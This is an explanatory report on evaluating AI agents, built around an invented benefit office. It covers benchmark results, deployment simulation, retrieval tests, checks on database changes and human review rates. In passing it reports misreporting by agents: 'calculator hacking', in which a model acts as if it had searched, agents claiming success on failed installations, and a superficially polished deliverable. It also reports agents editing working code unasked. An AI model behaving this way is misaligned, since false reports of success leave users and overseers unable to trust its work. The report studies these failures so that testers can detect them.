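The cut at 250 clusters removes every request in a smaller cluster, however important the request is. For privacy reasons, Koc and colleagues cannot release the requests or summary statistics about them, so outsiders can't tell what share of requests the cut removed or weight the tasks by how common each kind is. Every task counts equally in the score. If the benefit office clustered its mail this way, renewals would certainly survive the cut, but a letter that objects to a refusal without using the word "appeal" might be removed.

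The researchers then tested 19 models in five harnesses between 7 November and 2 December 2026, for a total of 84,600 attempts. An earlier version of the study, from November, covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. To pass, an attempt had to meet every criterion for correctness and safety. On average, 42.9% of single attempts passed (pass@1). Each combination of model, harness and effort setting made three attempts at every task. At least one attempt passed in 59.9% of these sets of three, but all three passed in only 26.5%.

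These figures don't mean that assistants fail at most everyday requests. The reviewers considered difficulty when they accepted tasks, and the all-or-nothing rule is strict. In a task about choosing a restaurant, most failed attempts picked the right restaurant but did not name all the required sources. ShellBench is more useful for comparing systems on the same work. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a sixth as much per attempt as GPT-6 Astra.

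The median gap between the best and worst models in the same harness was 47.9 percentage points, while the median gap between harnesses for the same model was 8.3 points. Among the five highest-scoring models, the gaps were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between harnesses. Comparing only the top five makes the gap between models smaller almost by definition, but an organisation that has already narrowed its choice to leading models has good reason to compare harnesses too.

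The agent failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of all attempts, for instance by recommending a duplicate payment. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% still failed on safety.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

ShellBench keeps the themes of real requests but replaces the users' circumstances with invented ones. OpenAI has developed a method, deployment simulation, that keeps the real conversations and replaces only the AI model's reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave, for example by inventing facts or producing hateful content. It works in five steps:

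1. The researchers draw messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the user's message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. An AI judge with fixed instructions measures how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
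5. After release, the researchers apply the same measurements to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Because the draw is random, common situations appear in the sample as often as they do in real use, without anyone having to guess them in advance. The method also makes it harder for a model to distinguish tests from real use. When the researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of traditional evaluations.

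Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, which had led earlier models to misbehave. Where the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts.

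Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine come from releases that the researchers analysed retrospectively. But the failures of the challenging prompts are still informative. Three of the six concerned extremist content, which none of the models had produced in response to those prompts, so the prompts did not reveal that its rate in real use was changing.

The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 behaviours but no better on average. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Looking only at those behaviours favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

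OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour's real rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7. Some errors were far larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

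To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own release. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any large difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. It accounted for most of the biggest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they ran the model through different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this. Testing a workflow on representative cases is therefore not enough if the test system differs from the real one.

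The sample also left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from OpenAI's employees, its Enterprise product, its coding agent Codex and its programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses the models. It included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Organisations that automate work often use systems that run through an API and read attached files, so the forecasts are weak evidence about a workflow like the benefit office's.

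OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for the oversampling, as in the stratified samples above. Until then, testers need deliberately difficult cases for rare and serious failures. Past conversations may also stop resembling future ones when a product gains new abilities.

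The main study replayed only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned misbehaviour in a chat. A benefit application depends on a chain of actions, where each action affects what happens next. In a separate experiment, the researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services, an AI judge could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones.

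The benefit office could adapt this by replaying last month's applications against a copy of its databases, restored to the day each application arrived. It would include extra appeals and cases with conflicting records, then weight the results to correct for the extra cases. This would work well until the new system does something the old process did not. If it asks the single parent for a payslip that no caseworker requested, the log contains no reply, so the testers need someone to play the applicant.

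## Testing retrieval: whether the system found and used the right information

In the invented benefit office, the AI system makes 920 wrong proposals a month. Sometimes the model misapplies the rules, and sometimes it never receives the right records. The office needs to know how often each happens, because a better model won't help much if the search keeps returning an old lease.

Many AI systems that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection, adds the results to the model's input, and the model answers from them. For each record that a case depends on, testers can ask four questions:

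1. **Was the record available?** The applicant may never have sent the new lease.
2. **Did the search find it?** The lease may be on file, but the search may return only the old one.
3. **Did the model use it?** The model may receive both leases and still calculate with the old rent.
4. **Does the answer rest on it?** The proposal may give the right rent and cite the new lease, although the model copied the figure from the application form. It would then repeat any mistake on the form.

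### What the search found

The usual measure of a search is recall at k, the share of the needed records that appear among the first k results. *TUSI* (2026), a set of Persian legal questions, uses it because an answer that misses a relevant provision may rest on incomplete legal reasoning. Suppose the single parent's application needs four records: the new lease, a payslip from each job and the current benefit rules. If the first five results include all but the weekend payslip, recall at 5 is 75%.

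The application would still go wrong, because without the weekend wages the model would subtract 30% of 1,100 euros from 900 and propose 570 euros, which is 120 too much. Testers should therefore also report the share of cases in which the search found every needed record. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) includes tasks that require an agent to find the right databases in a large catalogue. For tasks that needed separate contributions from several databases, the first ten results contained 84% of the required databases on average, but the complete set for only 61% of tasks.

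Recall also depends on the testers' list of needed records, which may leave out others that would do just as well. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) asked 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. One system answered 77% correctly, although its search found the designated passage for only 52%. Other passages probably contained enough of the answer. In the benefit office, a bank statement might prove the weekend wages as well as a payslip, so someone should check a sample of the apparent misses by hand.

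The list must also specify the right version of each record. Legal provisions change, as leases do, and *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) warns that a search can return a version that did not apply on the date in question.

### Whether the answer rests on the records

Citation support is the share of cited statements that the cited document supports. Suppose the proposal for the single parent contains four cited statements, about the rent, the main job, the weekend job and the rule on child support, but the citation for the weekend job points to the payslip from the main job. Citation support is then 75%, even if all four statements are true.

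In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) traced the needed facts from the search to the citations. They broke the answers to 200 medical questions into 1,924 essential facts, and 18 medical experts checked where each fact appeared. The first 16 passages from the search contained 40.7% of the facts, and the passages that GPT-4o cited contained 30.6%. Only 41% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. Newer models may cite better, but testers can use the same method to see where a system loses information.

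Even a citation that supports a statement doesn't prove that the statement came from the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that states from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document containing the same fact. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether copied wording could change which passage a model cites. The model answered a question from five passages. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, left the original source in place and asked again. The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9–15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on a set of web documents. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for larger ones.

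The benefit office can test the link more directly by changing a record. The testers raise the rent in a copy of the new lease from 900 to 950 euros and run the case again. The proposal should rise from 450 to 500 euros. If it stays at 450, the model took the rent from somewhere else.

### The substitution test

Testers often give a model the correct documents and judge its answer. This is a reasonable test of the model as one component, but it cannot detect a missing record or a failed search, because the testers have already found the documents themselves. If the invented office tested its system this way, it would expect 400 wrong proposals a month but get 920.

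Agents that must gather their own evidence can fail in further ways. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on 656 cases, such as refunding a duplicate charge. A program checked whether the agent had established the required facts before it acted. The best combination overall, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 97.7% of cases that only required judging a proposed action, but 60.3% of those that required investigating and then taking a single action. The two groups contained different cases, so the gap only roughly measures the added difficulty. Agents often stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the necessary evidence.

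The substitution test measures how much retrieval contributes to the errors. The testers run each case normally, then run it again with the correct records supplied by hand and everything else unchanged. In the invented office, wrong proposals fall from 920 to 400, so better retrieval could prevent about 520 of them, or 57%. The testers should repeat both runs several times, as with any end-to-end test.

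An intermediate run can narrow down the cause of the errors. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) first limits the search to the correct company filing, then to the correct pages. The benefit office could limit the search to the applicant's own file. If most errors then disappeared, the system had probably been confusing one applicant with another.

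The split between 520 and 400 is approximate because a case can have more than one fault. Suppose the search also returned the wrong lease in 150 of the 400 remaining cases. Supplying the right lease didn't correct these proposals, because the model had counted child support as income. The table shows the effect each repair would have.

| Repair in the invented office | Wrong proposals left | Reduction |
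|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | – |
| Perfect retrieval, same model | 400 | 520 |
| Same retrieval, perfect model | 670 | 250 |
| Both | 0 | 920 |

The two separate reductions add up to 770. The other 150 errors disappear only if the office makes both repairs, so retrieval had failed in at least some of the 400 remaining cases. To find these faults, the office could give a careful caseworker exactly the records the search returned and ask for the correct amount. If the caseworker can't work it out, the search has failed, whatever the model did afterwards.

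Faults can also cancel out. If the search misses the record of child support, a model that wrongly counts child support will still propose the correct 450 euros. With the full records, it would propose 390 euros. The 520 is therefore a net figure, and the testers should report how many proposals became correct and how many became wrong when the model was given the correct records.

Butler and Butler looked for such interactions by testing every combination of three search models and two language models. They found none in the correctness of answers, so the gains from a better search model and a better language model added up. But the choice of search model changed how closely the language models followed the retrieved passages. With the two weaker search models, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 lowered the share of supported answers by 9 or 10 percentage points, while with the strongest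 it made no detectable difference. Butler and Butler founded the company that makes the strongest search model, so its large lead deserves an independent check.

### Results from law and company documents

Two studies compared answers based on documents found by a normal search with answers to the same questions based on the correct documents. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) used 532 questions based on Canadian court decisions. An AI model wrote the questions, and law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers. *ENTLORE* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, 2026) used 907 questions about 2,341 anonymised company documents and averaged the results of eight models working as search agents.

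| Questions | Score with normal search | Score with correct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian law, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.3% | 58.1% |
| Canadian law, Gemma 4-E4B | 49.1% | 62.8% |
| Canadian law, Qwen 3.5-9B | 42.0% | 57.9% |
| Company, answer stated in one document | 48.5% | 87.4% |
| Company, answer combines several documents | 35.6% | 93.8% |
| Company, answer not stated in any document | 13.5% | 69.6% |

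In the legal study, the score is the share of an answer's claims that agree with the expert's answer. The searches found 41–46% of the reference documents within the first ten results. Limiting the search to the reference documents raised the scores by 14 to 16 percentage points, but the share of claims supported by the documents the model received rose by only 2 to 5 points. A judge who only compared answers with the retrieved documents would have missed most of the improvement, because the answers followed the wrong documents almost as closely as the right ones.

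The scores understate how good the legal answers were. A true claim counts against the model if the expert didn't mention it. Several court decisions can also support the same answer, and when experts reviewed the search results for 30 questions, they found relevant decisions that the reference list had omitted. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that legal tests need expert review as well as automatic scores.

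The last row of the table is a warning for offices whose records leave many facts unstated. One report might state that an engineer worked on a module, and others might show that the module was part of a project, but no document states that the engineer worked on the project. Even with the correct documents, the agents failed 30.4% of these questions, so better search alone would not have fixed those failures.

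The gap also depends on which search the testers start with. For answers stated in one document, a keyword search followed by a single call to the model scored 62.4%, compared with 48.5% for the agents. An office that ran the substitution test on the agents would therefore attribute more errors to retrieval than one that ran it on the keyword search. Zheng and colleagues call their split diagnostic rather than causal, because supplying the documents also changes how the agent navigates and reads them.

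### Cases the set needs

The table lists five kinds of case that the invented office should include, with the response that should count as correct.

| Kind of case | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | The file holds leases for 780 and 900 euros | Use 900 euros for March, but 780 for a late claim covering February |
| Conflicting records | A payslip shows 400 euros, and the employer's letter for the same month says 450 | Show the caseworker both figures and ask which is right |
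| Similar names | Two applicants in one building have the same name | Match records by application number and ignore the other person's payslip |
| Missing record | The file mentions a weekend job but has no payslip | Ask for the payslip before proposing an amount |
| Restricted record | An office employee has applied, and only a supervisor may open the file | Reveal nothing from the file to an ordinary caseworker |

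Testers can use the February claim to detect a system that has only learned to pick the newest document. When some records are restricted, testers should calculate recall only over the records the user may see. Otherwise, a search would score higher for breaking the access rules. Unavailable sources and files with hostile instructions need their own tests.

ShellBench, the test of everyday assistant tasks described earlier, contains several traps like these. Agents attempted each of the following tasks 846 times. In a freight task, 13.9% of attempts exposed private accounts of damaged goods. In a travel task with contacts called Meera Shah and Meera Iyer, 8.7% failed a criterion that required the agent to name the right one and keep client details from the other. In another, 9.7% failed to recognise that an old train journey no longer applied, or planned from other outdated records. These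 rates combine strong and weak models, and an agent could fail the last two criteria by leaving something out.

Asking a question can help a lot when the request or the records are ambiguous or incomplete. Luo and colleagues included 105 requests with two possible meanings, each of which required different databases. Agents identified exactly the right databases in 18–20% of cases when they could not ask a question, and in 58–61% when they could ask a simulated user one question. The benefit office should pair each file that lacks a payslip with an otherwise identical file that includes it, so that a system can't score well by always asking.

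### ShellBench's restaurant task

One ShellBench task shows how much a score can depend on a rule about sources. A user called Zainab needs a place for dinner with three friends after work. The agent receives 180 files and must write a short note that recommends one restaurant, rules out the restaurants that almost fit, and names "the exact files" behind the decision on budget and timing.

The files contain an old web page that lists Marlowe Bistro as open, and an email from the same day saying it is closed for a private event. Baan Thai has a free table, but not at the nearby branch. One friend is allergic to shellfish and another to sesame. The correct choice is Kesar Kitchen, where Zainab already has a booking that mentions both allergies.

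Agents chose Kesar Kitchen in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but only 220 attempts (26%) met all nine criteria. Another 518 failed only because the note did not name all the required sources. Without that criterion, 738 attempts (87%) would have passed.

The criterion is reasonable because the user asked for the files, so a note without them is incomplete. The files also let a reader who doubts the recommendation check it much faster.

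But the criterion requires a group chat, Zainab's calendar, a spreadsheet of past dinner costs, the booking confirmation and a list of vouchers, all five. The request doesn't specify how many files count as decisive. The chat includes when Zainab leaves work and when she has to be back online, so an agent could reasonably work out the timing from the chat and the booking without citing the calendar. The AI judge may also have been too strict with some attempts. In a sample of its decisions from across ShellBench, human reviewers confirmed 186 of its 198 passing verdicts but only 64 of its 80 failing verdicts.

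The 518 failures are weak evidence about retrieval because, as Koc and colleagues note, the counts cannot show which files an agent read. An agent may read all five files and name three, or name a file it barely used. Of the 100 tasks, 77 have at least one criterion about naming sources.

The criterion is a fair test of whether the user can check the answer, but it is too strict to be the only test of whether the agent found a suitable restaurant. The benefit office should score separately whether the amount is right and whether the caseworker can check it. It could tell the system to cite a record for every figure that affects the amount, and accept any record that proves the figure. A proposal of 450 euros without a source for the weekend wages would then count as the right amount with an incomplete justification, and the caseworker would know that the wages still need checking.

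## Testing the action: whether the right thing changed and nothing else did

After a caseworker in the invented benefit office approves the proposed 450 euros, the AI system still has to record the award, pay the money and write to the applicant. Testers compare the records before and after the run because the system's closing message may be wrong.

### Comparing the records before and after

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe a test environment called Thinkingbox that makes this comparison automatically. Researchers at Microsoft and four universities built it for business tasks such as refunding an order or changing a hotel booking. Each attempt has five steps:

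1. The software resets the databases to a fixed starting state and gives the attempt its own copy, so that nothing carries over from an earlier one.
2. The agent receives a request and talks to a simulated user, played by a language model. The user knows some facts that the request leaves out, and reveals them only if the agent asks.
3. The attempt ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a limit.
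4. The software extracts every change the agent made to the databases.
5. A program runs a set of checks on the final state and the changes. The attempt passes only if all the checks hold.

The last step amounts to multiplication:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Li and colleagues write the verdict as V(x, ρ) = ∏ cᵢ(s_T, e, ρ), where x is the task, ρ is the record of the attempt, s_T is the final state and e is the list of changes. Each of the m checks, cᵢ, equals 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Because the checks are multiplied together, a single failed check makes the verdict 0.

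For the single parent's application, the office could use four checks.

| Check | Holds if | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Award | The file contains one award of 450 euros a month | The system records 330 euros, or records the award twice |
| Payment | One payment of 450 euros goes to the current account | The money goes to the old joint account |
| Letter | The applicant gets one letter with the right amount, in a language they can read | The letter is in the official language |
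| Everything else | No other record, payment or message has changed | The system overwrites the applicant's phone number |

If the system gets the award, payment and letter right but overwrites the phone number, the verdict is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The last check is the hardest to write, because nobody can list every unwanted change in advance. The simplest solution is to compare the whole database with the correct final state and treat any difference as a failure. The office would have to exempt fields that differ on every run, such as the time of the last login.

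These checks don't require a particular sequence of steps, but each Thinkingbox task has only one correct final state, so the benchmark leaves out work with several defensible outcomes. For such work, the office could list all the acceptable final states or ask a person to judge the result.

The evaluation set also needs cases in which the right action is to change nothing. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave coding agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. All four models edited the working code in 60–90% of their runs. They are older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but the test is easy to repeat with newer ones. In the benefit office, the equivalent is an applicant sending the same form twice.

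### How failed attempts look from outside

The Thinkingbox benchmark contains 507 workflows at five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 66.5%.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models to find out how many failures a simpler test would miss. In 84.9% of them, the agent ended cleanly, meaning that its final message signalled completion and contained no question. In 80.9%, the agent ended cleanly and had also used a tool that changes records. In 67.2%, both of these were true and the last tool response contained no explicit error. An office that monitored only these signals would count most of the failures as finished work. The signals are deliberately crude, though, and a person who read the whole conversation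 would probably notice more.

Comparing the databases showed a wrong value in 77.6% of the failed attempts, an unwanted extra change in 43.3% and a missing change in 25.4%. Some attempts had more than one of these faults.

In one failed attempt, a recently promoted bank employee with read-only access to an application asked for permission to edit. Under the bank's policy, the agent should have treated this as a new access request. Instead, it tried to grant the permission directly, the tool returned an error because the employee already had access, and the agent never recovered. On average across models, about 80% of failures included a problem the agent didn't fix, such as a tool error or an unsuccessful search. The researchers put each failure in the first category that fitted, so tool errors did not necessarily cause 80% of the failures.

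The success rates also depend on the simulated user, who is always cooperative and never changes their mind. AI judges flagged 6.3% of the user's follow-up messages as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, and human reviewers confirmed about half of a sample of those flags. An office that uses simulated applicants should check their messages too, since an agent may fail because the applicant gave it false information.

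### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, testers use three measures for repeated attempts:

- **pass@1** is the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over cases.
- **pass@k** is the share of cases on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the share of cases on which all k attempts succeed.

For one case with success probability p, and attempts that don't affect each other, the last two are:

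pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Testers calculate these for each case and then average over the cases. They can't take a shortcut by raising the overall pass@1 to the power k. Suppose that half the cases always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time:

pass@1 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%

pass^5 = 0.5 × 1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 66%

The shortcut would give 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is too low because all the failures come from the same half of the cases. The shortcut is correct only if every case has the same success rate. Otherwise it underestimates pass^k.

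With real agents, the shortcut can be far off. For Claude Opus 5 on Thinkingbox, it would predict that 0.03% of workflows succeed 20 times in a row, but the measured figure is 47.5%. The table compares four of the models Li and colleagues tested.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Workflows passed all 20 times | Workflows failed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
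| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeed about equally often on a single attempt. But GPT-6 Astra is much more predictable, with 378 workflows on which it either always passes or always fails, compared with 99 for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 can complete almost every workflow at least once in 20 attempts, but it completes few of them every time.

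A pass^k score also depends on how testers estimate it. Li and colleagues raise each workflow's observed success rate to the power k, which gives some credit to a workflow that passed 19 times out of 20. If they counted only workflows that passed all 20 times, Kimi-K3 would score 13.4% instead of 17.6%. Testers who have made more than k attempts can avoid this bias by calculating the chance that k of those attempts, drawn at random, all succeeded. For 16 successes in 20 attempts, this gives a pass^5 of 28%, while 0.8⁵ is 33%.

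The right measure depends on what happens after a failure. An organisation can use pass@k when failed attempts do no harm and someone can recognise the successful one. For example, a programmer can generate five versions of a function and keep the one that passes the tests. For the benefit office, pass@k would be misleading, because a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong account.

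For applications that the office processes once, pass@1 determines how many go wrong each month. pass^k matters when the system repeats a task for the same person. If it recalculated an applicant's benefit every month and was right 98% of the time, with independent errors, the applicant would have only a 78% chance of a year without a mistake. Comparing the two also helps the office decide how to handle failures. If the system always fails on the same kinds of case, the office can send those straight to caseworkers, but if failures are scattered, it can't tell in advance which cases need a person.

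An agent can also be consistently wrong. Mehta ran four models five times on each of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a software project's own tests decide whether a bug fix works. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 of its runs, but only 44% worked. On 19 of the 50 problems, all five of its fixes failed. The failed fixes for the same problem resembled each other far more than fixes for unrelated problems did, and Mehta concludes that the agent misread the problem in the same way each time. The comparison somewhat favors this explanation, since any two fixes for the same bug will share some code. Still, the benefit office shouldn't treat five identical proposals as evidence that the amount is right.

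### Actions that cannot be undone and work left half done

The system can do harm on the way to a correct final state. Suppose it pays 450 euros into the old joint account, notices the mistake, reverses the transfer and pays the right account. A test that checked only the final balances would pass this attempt, even though the former partner has learned about the benefit and could have spent the money before the reversal.

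To catch it, the office could replace the bank's payment service with a stand-in that records every payment order, including those the system later cancels. Letters and emails need the same treatment because nobody can unsend them. The test should count each order and message as a separate change, even if a later one corrects it.

Testers also have to check the order of events for any action that is hard to reverse. Some Thinkingbox workflows require the agent to get the user's confirmation before such an update. In the benefit office, the caseworker has to approve a payment before the system makes it. If the approval comes a minute after the payment, the final records may look the same, but the system has paid out money without authority.

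All-or-nothing scoring gives the same zero to a system that did nothing and to one that finished two steps out of three, although stopping partway can be worse than doing nothing. If the system does nothing, the application stays in the queue and a caseworker will eventually find it. If it records the award but never sends the payment, the file looks finished and nobody has a reason to open it again. If it pays without recording the award, the next person to open the file may approve a second payment.

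Thinkingbox fails agents for similar faults, such as changing only part of a group booking or closing a new employee's onboarding ticket too early. The benefit office should keep the strict verdict for its success rate, since the applicant needs all the steps completed. But it should also record which checks failed, and whether the system left the file open and notified a caseworker of the remaining steps, because a system that stops halfway and reports it is much safer than one that marks the application as complete.

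### False reports of success

Checking the final state alone doesn't test whether what the agent reports is true. In 477 of the 507 Thinkingbox workflows, the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's final message. An agent could therefore make the right refund, tell the customer the wrong amount and still pass. Li and colleagues accept this limitation because judging every message would make the verdicts less consistent.

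*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents reported with what they had achieved. Each of its 51 tasks required an agent to install the software from a published research paper on an empty computer and leave a short summary of the result. A hidden program then ran a small version of one of the paper's experiments. The five models, which included GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed 181 of 255 attempts.

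In 102 of these failures, the agent itself chose to stop. It reported success in 60 of them and partial success in 32. 74 attempts passed, and the agent reported at least one of those as a partial success, so at most 73 of its reports of success were true and at least 45% were false.

The agents usually had some basis for their reports. In all 12 cases where GPT-5.3-Codex stopped by itself and failed, it had run a real test first, but the test was too easy or checked the wrong thing. In one case, it installed software for adapting language models, tried it successfully on a toy model, and reported success. The paper's experiment needed another library, which the agent had never installed. The instructions had only asked for "a simple test", so this looks more like poor judgement than deception.

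Other misleading results are harder to excuse. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project in which a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this.

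The benefit office could compare each statement in the system's closing message with the final state and report two rates: the share of failed runs that the system reports as successes, and the share of reported successes that are false. Suppose that 40 of 400 test runs end in the wrong state, and that the system reports success in 30 of those and in all 360 correct runs. The first rate is 30 of 40, or 75%, and the second is 30 of 390, or about 8%. The first measures how well the system detects its own failures. The second is more useful to a caseworker who has read that a payment went through and is deciding whether to check it.

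### Whether the person who needs the result would accept it

A program can check an account balance, but it is worse at judging whether a colleague can work with what the system produced. Software projects provide good evidence on this because they often have both automated tests and maintainers, who decide whether to merge a change into the official code.

In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to code from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the 265 that had passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for how strict they were with human work. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem.

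To make the adjustment, the researchers also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. An AI model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time, half the rate for human-written changes, would get an adjusted score of 50%. Without this baseline, readers would have blamed the AI models for rejections that came partly from the maintainers' taste. On average, the models' adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests.

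The experiment probably understates what the agents could have achieved in practice. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after reading the maintainer's comments. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. The result is better evidence about the tests, which passed many changes that maintainers would have rejected.

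*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, as a measure of whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version grades changes using hidden tests and criteria written by maintainers, covering behaviour, effects on existing features, style and the project's conventions.

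Written criteria make grading easier to repeat, but they work less well when quality is hard to define. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. The researchers first tried a detailed list of criteria for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to asking only whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as the commissioned work. Trained evaluators compare its files with the professional's and explain their decision. They agree with each other more than 94% of the time.

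The best system passed this test on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The newer systems could revise their work. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out.

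The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted the judge so that it matched the average human result on four earlier models. But it accepted too much work from newer models, with estimated project pass rates of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, two to three times the rates that human evaluators found. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a judge like this could help an organisation choose between systems, but not decide whether one is good enough to use.

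Even a high score on the Remote Labor Index would not cover the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. For example, Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client. The benefit office couldn't exclude contact with applicants, because many applications arrive incomplete.

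The office can borrow the acceptance test, however. It could give caseworkers a mix of files completed by the AI system and by their colleagues, without saying which were which, and ask whether they would take over each file without redoing any work. If they accept 80% of their colleagues' files and 60% of the system's, the system's acceptance rate is 75% of the human rate. Since caseworkers can normally send work back, the office should also let the system revise each rejected file once, and should report the acceptance rate before and after the revisions. The office should test the letters on applicants instead of caseworkers, by asking them to read a letter and explain what they have to do next and by when.

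## Testing human review: how many errors the reviewer catches

In the invented benefit office, a caseworker must approve every proposal before any money is paid. Organisations often tolerate earlier mistakes because they rely on a review like this to catch them. But the reviewer is part of the system too, and makes errors at a rate testers can measure. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that long use of AI systems can wear down the skills and attention overseers need.

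### What review adds

Testers need two rates to describe a reviewer. The escape rate is the share of wrong proposals that get past the reviewer. The overturn rate is the share of right proposals that the reviewer wrongly changes. Together they determine how many final decisions are right:

right decisions = right proposals × (1 − overturn rate) + wrong proposals × (1 − escape rate)

The invented office's system makes 920 wrong proposals a month. Caseworkers catch and correct 60% of them, leaving 368 uncorrected. They also overturn 1% of the 9,080 correct proposals, or about 91. The table compares these results with those for no review and for a 30% catch rate.

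| Each month in the invented office | No review | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals corrected | 0 | 552 | 276 |
| Wrong proposals that escape | 920 | 368 | 644 |
| Right proposals overturned | 0 | 91 | 91 |
| Wrong final decisions | 920 | 459 | 735 |
| Final decisions that are right | 90.8% | 95.4% | 92.7% |

If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, overall accuracy would drop by less than three percentage points, which a manager might not notice, but 60% more applicants would get a wrong decision.

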